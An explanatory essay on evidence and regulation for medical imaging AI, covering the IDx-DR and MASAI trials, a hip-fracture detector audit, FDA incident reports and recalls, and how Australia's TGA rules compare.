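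Louis Plesner and colleagues in Copenhagen later tested Oakden-Rayner's concern and found evidence to support it. According to the Radiological Society of North America, they wanted to know whether AI's mistakes were worse on average than radiologists'. They ran a commercial program on chest X-rays from 1,961 patients, 1,231 of whom had an abnormality. When they set the program to miss the same share of abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' original reports, it made critical misses in 2.2% of the abnormal cases, compared with 1.1% for the reports.

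A stricter threshold largely solved the problem. When the program caught at least 95.4% of the abnormal X-rays, it had no more critical misses than the reports did. At 99% sensitivity, it could still clear 47% of the normal X-rays. These were retrospective results, but they suggest that a normal detector could be reasonably safe if its maker accepted that it would save less work.

### IDx-DR and the first autonomous diagnosis

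The FDA authorised the first autonomous diagnostic AI, IDx-DR, through its De Novo route in April 2018. The system checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist.

Oakden-Rayner saw the appeal of using AI to screen people with diabetes for eye disease. About half of them don't have their eyes checked often enough, and a wrong referral decision rarely threatens a patient's sight immediately. But Oakden-Rayner worried that the FDA had approved the screening system without clinical testing.

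That description was too harsh. The company had enrolled 900 people with diabetes, none with a history of retinopathy, at ten primary care sites in the United States. Existing staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after a short training course. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin judged the patients' eyes from separate, more detailed images. The company had set its targets in advance.

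| | Target | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | More than 85% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | More than 82.5% | 90.7% |

The results come from the 819 patients with complete data. The system produced an answer for 96% of the patients whose eyes the experts could grade. It missed about one in eight patients with more than mild disease.

This prospective study avoided much of the laboratory effect because it took place in the clinics where the company meant to sell the product, with the kind of staff who would use it. It also contradicts Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon's statement a year later that a head-to-head reader study was the level of evidence the FDA required "even for an autonomous system".

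In 2021 Oakden-Rayner said that none of the roughly 100 AI tools cleared by then had been tested under clinical trial conditions. IDx-DR is a counterexample if "clinical trial" has its usual broad meaning. The remark is more defensible if it refers to randomised trials of patient outcomes, because the IDx-DR study had no comparison group and measured only accuracy, not whether patients went to a specialist, had treatment or kept their sight.

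How much this matters depends on the disease. Doctors have effective treatments for diabetic retinopathy, so it's reasonable to expect that finding more of it will save some people's sight, provided they turn up for treatment. In a later randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes at Johns Hopkins, everyone offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor in the usual way. That is a benefit, although the trial did not measure eyesight either.

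### What Oakden-Rayner asks for

Oakden-Rayner wants randomised trials, above all for "risk-critical" systems, where mistakes could do serious harm. In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon conceded that no regulator was seriously considering drug-style trials before marketing, and feared that none would until after a medical AI disaster.

In 2007 a radiologist named Hall, whose editorial accompanied the first Fenton study, agreed that CAD needed larger controlled trials. But Hall warned that they would be "expensive, controversial, indeterminate, or quickly passé", as quoted by MDedge. Going out of date is even more of a problem for AI trials, because a company may replace its software several times before a long trial ends.

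The FDA matches the evidence it asks for to the risk. According to Oakden-Rayner, the agency takes the "pragmatic" position that companies can safely sell low- and medium-risk AI without randomised trials if they monitor it after sale. There is a good case for this, because a trial costs a company about the same whether its software finds strokes or measures the angle of a bone, and patients can suffer if useful software arrives years late.

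But the FDA's treatment of CAD shows how the approach can go wrong. In *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2018), the FDA proposed moving CAD for mammograms and several other kinds of image from class III to class II. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*, the agency said this would reduce the burden on companies and give patients "more timely access". Mulero (2018), in *CDRH Down-Classifies Some Radiological Imaging Devices*, describes the proposal as part of an effort to better balance data from before and after sale. The FDA finalized the change in January 2020.

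By then the large studies of CAD in practice had been public for years. The new rules still require a company to show that its software improves readers' performance, but companies normally do this with a reader study, and reader studies had made the old CAD look useful.

Companies also have little financial reason to do more. Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that investors value AI start-ups largely on milestones such as FDA clearance. They add that insurers may pay for a cleared device whether or not it has been shown to help patients. Medicare's payments for CAD are an early example.

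### Three devices out of 1,357

The count by Abulibdeh and colleagues of devices tested on patient-centred outcomes seems to support Oakden-Rayner strongly, but it depends on how they searched.

They used software to collect trial registration numbers from the FDA's 510(k) summary pages, then looked up the trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register. They also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each device's name with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They found 34 devices with registered trials. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another surrogate in 28 of these trials, workflow in three, and an outcome that mattered directly to patients in the other three. They did not include a trial in this last group if it recorded deaths only as a secondary measure.

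This method will miss trials, because a company may register one without the number appearing on the FDA's page, and some of the summaries were not available in full. Another survey suggests that it misses many. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covered only 691 devices, cleared up to 2023, but found 53 with at least some prospectively collected data. Six had randomised trials. The newer paper's abstract also describes all 34 trials as prospective, while one of its tables lists four as retrospective.

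The denominator is also a problem because it includes scanners and image-processing tools, for which a trial with deaths as the main outcome would make little sense. The researchers didn't sort the devices by risk or by how independently they work, so the paper doesn't show how many of the risk-critical systems lack trials. They also didn't compare the devices with ones without AI, many of which have limited evidence too.

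Still, the true number would have to be many times higher to change the basic picture. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had registered trials, compared with 12 of the 126 cardiology devices. Even in the survey that found more prospective data, 252 of the 305 devices with a known method of data collection had relied on retrospective data.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a compromise on timing. Companies would run retrospective tests on diverse patients before clearance and a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance. Trials of patient outcomes, with at least 2,000 patients, would come afterwards. Products would reach doctors sooner than under Oakden-Rayner's ideal, but patients would use them for years before the most important results arrived.

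### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the best evidence that a large randomised trial of imaging AI is possible. Kristina Lång of Lund University and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women who attended breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022 to a control group or an AI group. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the program's marks on suspicious areas.

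| | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive. Some of these cancers might never have caused trouble, so finding more of them isn't necessarily good. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. These include cancers that screening missed, and they are often aggressive.

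The interval-cancer results came out in early 2026. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a 12% reduction. But the margin of error ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the reduction could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI was not more than 20% worse, and it did. Even with more than 100,000 women, the trial had only 175 interval cancers to compare, and measuring deaths would take a much larger or longer trial.

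MASAI weakens the argument that trials of AI are impractical. The researchers enrolled everyone in about 20 months, within a screening programme that was already running, and the women needed no extra appointments. A program for a rare disease, or one sold to hospitals without shared records, would be much harder to test. The trial also confirms that good evidence takes years to gather, as the main result came almost five years after the first woman joined, by which time Transpara's maker had released newer versions.

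The result does not carry over easily to the United States. Most of the work saved in Sweden came from removing the second reading, and in American clinics usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram. American radiologists also recall far more women, about 9% in the digital CAD study against 2% in MASAI, so the same program could affect their decisions differently. The trial used one AI product in one region, with mostly experienced radiologists.

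CAD's history is a reason for caution, because it matched a second reader in the English trial but failed to improve the work of single readers in American clinics. Modern AI is much more accurate than CAD, so it may well do better, but only an American trial can show whether it does. In 2025, researchers in California announced one called PRISM, which will randomly assign hundreds of thousands of mammograms in five states to a radiologist working with or without AI.

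## Monitoring after sale, and the comparison with Australia

Companies sell most medical AI without a trial of whether it helps patients, so some failures will only appear once doctors are using it. As a stopgap, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon therefore proposed testing devices on dangerous subgroups before clearance and monitoring them after sale.

Monitoring is a poor substitute for a trial because it can find a failure only after it has happened to a patient. In the thesis, Oakden-Rayner wrote that the safety of the FDA's approach, which relies on monitoring in place of trials, "is yet to be tested". But hospitals would need monitoring even if every product had been tested in a trial, because a trial of one version at five hospitals provides little evidence of how the next version will perform at a sixth.

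### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding the ways an AI system fails. Oakden-Rayner was one of the paper's two main contributors. The procedure combines a general AI auditing method, adapted from Raji and colleagues, with failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering technique in which people list what could go wrong with a process before it does. The aim is to find the worst mistake a system can make, whereas most tests measure average performance.

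They also count a correct answer as an error if the program reached it for a bad reason, such as calling a mole cancerous because a surgeon had drawn on the skin around it. Such a program will probably be wrong when the ink is missing.

In the first stage, scoping, the auditor writes down what the software is for and what good it should do. For example, a hip-fracture detector might be meant for X-rays of emergency patients, to get people into surgery sooner. If a hospital is using it on other patients, the auditor already has something to investigate.

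In the mapping stage, the auditor traces each step of the patient's care, before and after the software, and lists the possible failures. The auditor then scores each failure by how severe it would be, how often it might occur and how likely staff are to notice it in time. Liu and colleagues warn that these scores are subjective. The scores help an auditor decide what to look at first, but no particular score means a system is safe.

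The auditor next collects "artifacts", which include test data, earlier results, descriptions of the training data and access to the software itself. Companies rarely let outsiders inspect their code, but an auditor can learn most of what matters by running new cases through the program. Confirmed diagnoses for those cases are harder to get, because hospitals don't routinely record one for every scan, so an auditor may have to rely on complaints and incident registers.

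The testing stage has three parts. An expert looks for patterns in the program's mistakes. The auditor also measures performance in subgroups, first easy ones such as age and sex, then the dangerous variants identified during mapping. Finally, the auditor may try to make the program fail. Researchers did this with a Covid-19 detector and found that the left and right markers on chest X-rays could cause it to make errors.

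In the last stage, reflection, the developer or hospital decides what to do. The developer can retrain the program, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can't alter the program, but it can have doctors check more of the results, exclude some patients or stop using it. Liu and colleagues particularly like "hard stops", where the hospital agrees in advance on a minimum level of performance and withdraws the software if it falls below it. They also point out that excluding patients could create a two-tier service, with worse care for the excluded group.

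### Auditing a hip-fracture detector

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried the method on their own program, which looks for hip fractures on X-rays of emergency patients. It was trained on 45,786 hip images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital.

In a reader study of 400 X-rays, half of which showed a fracture, the program had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. The team combined the radiologists' results using the summary-curve method from *Docs are ROCs*. At the chosen threshold, the program missed nine of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm.

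The team then ran the same program on 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California.

| | Adelaide | Stanford, same threshold | Stanford, new threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Sensitivity | 95.5% | 75.0% | 97.4% |
| Specificity | 99.5% | 100% | 87.8% |

The AUC hardly changed, because the program still gave most fractures higher scores than healthy hips. But many of those scores were now too low to trigger an alert, so the program missed a quarter of the fractures. The team had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to restore sensitivity. They had no explanation for the change, and judged that the original setting would make the program "clinically unusable in the new environment".

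The Stanford set had only 40 fractures, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Even the top of that range is well below the Adelaide result. A hospital that bought the program because of its AUC would have had no warning of the lower sensitivity, and would have needed local X-rays with known diagnoses to find the right threshold.

The audit first labelled the Adelaide fractures by location and by how far the bone had moved. Oakden-Rayner found no subgroup in which the program did alarmingly badly. It was slightly worse than the radiologists on nine subtle fractures (an AUC of 0.964 against 0.982) and better on severely displaced ones (1.0 against 0.946).

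Oakden-Rayner then examined the ten mistakes one by one and noticed several hips with abnormal bones. A search of all 400 X-rays found six such cases, with either Paget's disease, which disrupts bone growth, or a badly deformed femoral head. The program was wrong on three of the six, compared with 2.5% of all cases. It also missed a fracture in which the bone was well out of place, a mistake a radiologist would be unlikely to make.

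Heat maps of the image areas that most influenced the program suggested a reason for that miss. The program relied mainly on the inner edge of the bone and often ignored the outer edge, even when the break there was obvious. In the missed case, the fragments may have lined up to look like an intact inner edge. The researchers called this explanation speculative.

They recommended watching for false alarms in patients with deformed hips, and excluding these patients if the problem proved real. They still planned a randomised trial as the next step, and the audit gave them specific failures to look for in it.

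The team acknowledged that six patients are far too few for a reliable error rate, and described the audit as a way to discover possible problems that others could then test properly. They also had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, and the program could not handle hips with metal implants. They found the most serious problem, the threshold at Stanford, by testing at a second hospital rather than by searching through individual mistakes.

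Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon had already admitted that human audits find only fairly large effects, because a person can only notice patterns that are visible in the number of images they can look through. A program that misses 8% of cancers in one group and 5% in another would probably pass such an audit.

The rarity of abnormal bones in the Adelaide X-rays, about one in 67, is a good argument for targeted monitoring. An auditor who reviewed X-rays at random would need to read more than 3,300 to see 50 such patients. Searching radiologists' reports for Paget's disease and similar terms would find 50 much faster. Targeting only works for problems that somebody already suspects, so Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon suggest starting with the known dangerous subgroups and then looking for clusters of errors outside them.

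### Incident reports in the United States

The FDA does not require hospitals to run audits like this. It relies heavily on reports of things going wrong. Device makers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again, according to Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*. Importers and hospitals have reporting duties too, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

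Thomson (2023) described some of these incidents in *A new breed of AI is changing healthcare*, a Sydney Morning Herald article for which Oakden-Rayner gave an interview. A computer-assisted needle missed its target and punctured a patient's spine. A diabetic patient deteriorated rapidly after a computer recommended the wrong dose of insulin. An ultrasound examination failed to identify an obvious heart condition, and the patient died. Australian researchers called such cases an "early warning sign", according to the version republished by the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR).

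None of these reports proves that AI caused the harm. The patient may have moved as the needle went in, or somebody may have entered the wrong blood sugar reading. Many AI devices also contain a lot of ordinary hardware and software that can fail. Researchers who reviewed 429 reports about AI devices in 2024 judged that 108 might involve the AI and that 148 contained too little information to tell.

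Most reports don't describe an injury. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 266 reports in which 16% described harm and 4% near misses. The review concludes that such reports can't provide a reliable rate of harm. Nobody knows how many times doctors used the devices without incident, or how many incidents went unreported.

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* says that regulators are receiving more claims of injuries involving AI. The increase may mean that safety is worsening, but the number of devices has also grown quickly.

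Underreporting is probably worst for the software Oakden-Rayner writes about. A surgeon notices when a needle goes into the wrong place, but if a program fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, nobody knows there is anything to report. When another doctor finds the tumour a year later, it looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* similarly questions whether MAUDE, which the FDA built for devices in general, captures the problems particular to AI.

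CAD's failure in American mammography shows what incident reports miss. No single report could have revealed it, because it only showed up in large comparisons.

### Recalls

A recall is better evidence of a fault than an incident report, because the company or the FDA has decided that the product needs correction or removal. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls of 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls.

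The most widely quoted finding is that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for 510(k) devices in general. The 43% is a share of the recalls, not of all the devices. Lee and colleagues estimated that 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year.

The 43% is also somewhat misleading because many AI devices are new. A device cleared in 2023 couldn't have had a recall in its fifth year by the time of the study in November 2024, so early recalls were bound to make up a large share. When the researchers allowed for this, they estimated that about 6.5% of devices had a recall within three years and 8.2% within five. The risk was still highest in the first year.

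Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This supports Oakden-Rayner's view that weak evidence before clearance leads to problems later, although the finding relies on the FDA's incomplete public summaries. The study provides little support for preferring prospective to retrospective validation. Among recalled devices, those with prospective validation averaged 2.0 recalls each, compared with 1.9 for those with retrospective validation and 3.4 for those with none.

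A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser, Caiani and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had a 39% higher rate of recall, but the margin of error ran from 16% lower to 252% higher. The researchers concluded that missing evidence was associated with more recalls, which is a stronger claim than this result justifies. Their data also suggested that recalls were more common among devices that people had used incorrectly, although that result was also uncertain.

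Lee and colleagues suggest temporary clearances that would expire unless the company produced confirmatory data. This would give companies a financial reason to do the studies Oakden-Rayner wants, while letting patients use the product before the results were in.

### Changing the software after clearance

Software changes far more often than most medical devices, so an audit of one version may not apply to the next. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received version updates.

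A company normally needs a new clearance to make a significant change to a device. The exception is a "predetermined change control plan", in which the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans at the end of 2024, and TechTarget notes that the recommendations are not binding.

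These plans could solve the problem that the hip-fracture team found at Stanford. A company could get advance approval for a method of setting the threshold at each hospital, using local X-rays. But a retrained version might pass the agreed tests and still do worse in clinics, for the reasons Oakden-Rayner gives for distrusting tests before the first clearance.

The FDA's expectations for routine monitoring are less clear. Oakden-Rayner says the agency requires it, citing the 2017 guidance on clinical evaluation, which has since been withdrawn. That guidance said companies would keep collecting data on real-world performance. Companies must still report deaths, injuries and malfunctions, but this duty doesn't require them to check whether their software is still accurate.

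Harvey (2026) reports in *Sharp focus* that regulators in the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from approval to real-world use during 2026. Harvey, who has written with Oakden-Rayner on trials of AI, thinks patients could benefit, but only if governments enforce monitoring after sale and somebody pays for it.

### How Australia's rules compare

Oakden-Rayner does not seem to have published a direct comparison of the FDA with Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), but the TGA's rules and documents show some important differences from the FDA's.

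Australia has four main risk classes for devices of this kind: I, IIa, IIb and III. It changed its rules for software in 2021, after a rise in the number of products able to "inform, drive or replace clinical decisions", in the words of the TGA's *Understanding if changes to software-based medical device regulation affect you*. The class now depends partly on who makes the diagnosis. Software that itself diagnoses a disease that could kill a patient without urgent treatment is in class III, while software that only gives a health professional information for the same diagnosis is in class IIb.

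This fits Oakden-Rayner's warning that software becomes more dangerous as doctors become less involved. The FDA also considers how a product will be used, but it put the autonomous IDx-DR in class II. The two countries' classes are not equivalent, so a higher class in Australia doesn't necessarily mean a stricter test.

Duffy (2024) writes in *Regulation Of Software and AI* that a product's class determines the minimum assessment it needs. From class IIa upwards, the manufacturer must have certification for its quality management system, the procedures it uses to design and make the product. Australia also expects clinical evidence for every device, whereas most 510(k) submissions contain no clinical data. That evidence can include published literature and data from similar products, so the requirement is much less strict than it sounds. Neither country generally requires a randomised trial.

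The TGA also accepts evidence from comparable overseas regulators. *Australian Medtech*, by the consultancy Fifth Quadrant, estimates that about 85% of medical devices reach Australia through a shortened process that uses FDA clearances, European certificates or an international audit of the manufacturer. That figure covers all kinds of device and several kinds of foreign approval, so it doesn't show how many AI products enter Australia on FDA evidence alone. Still, if the FDA clears a program based on a weak retrospective test, the same test could help it into Australian hospitals. Abulibdeh and colleagues say FDA clearance often serves as a gateway to other countries as well.

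The American and Australian systems look much alike after sale. In Australia, the company that supplies a device must report serious incidents to the TGA, and a 2023 law extended reporting to hospitals from March 2026. These reports have the same weakness as American ones, since doctors can't report a missed diagnosis that they don't know about. The countries differ more on software updates, where Fifth Quadrant says the TGA has not adopted an equivalent of the FDA's change control plans.

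The Australian government reviewed its rules as part of a wider programme on safe and responsible AI. The TGA published the results in July 2025 in *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*. According to the Chambers legal briefing *Ensuring healthy levels of AI regulation*, the agency plans no dramatic changes. It will consider targeted amendments but has given no timetable.

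One of its main concerns was AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write the doctor's notes. Their developers say scribes are not medical devices, and monitoring can't do much about a product that its maker never registered. The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny* reports that the TGA wants to review whether scribes are medical devices and, if so, whether they comply with the rules.

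The radiologists' college says in its ethical principles that when AI goes wrong, responsibility for decisions about care "rests principally with the medical practitioner". Pomegranate Health, a podcast from Australasia's college of physicians, quotes the passage. The rule is reasonable for doctors who can check the software's work, but the Cologne experiment on automation bias makes it less reassuring. It is also hard to apply to software that works without a doctor.

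The college has also recommended that every imaging department or practice appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit its AI regularly. This is close to what Oakden-Rayner wants, and a hospital could do it without waiting for the TGA or the FDA. The main obstacle is finding radiologists with those skills. Liu and colleagues noted that neither medical nor technical courses teach the necessary combination of skills, and that suitably trained clinicians were rare in both Australia and Britain.
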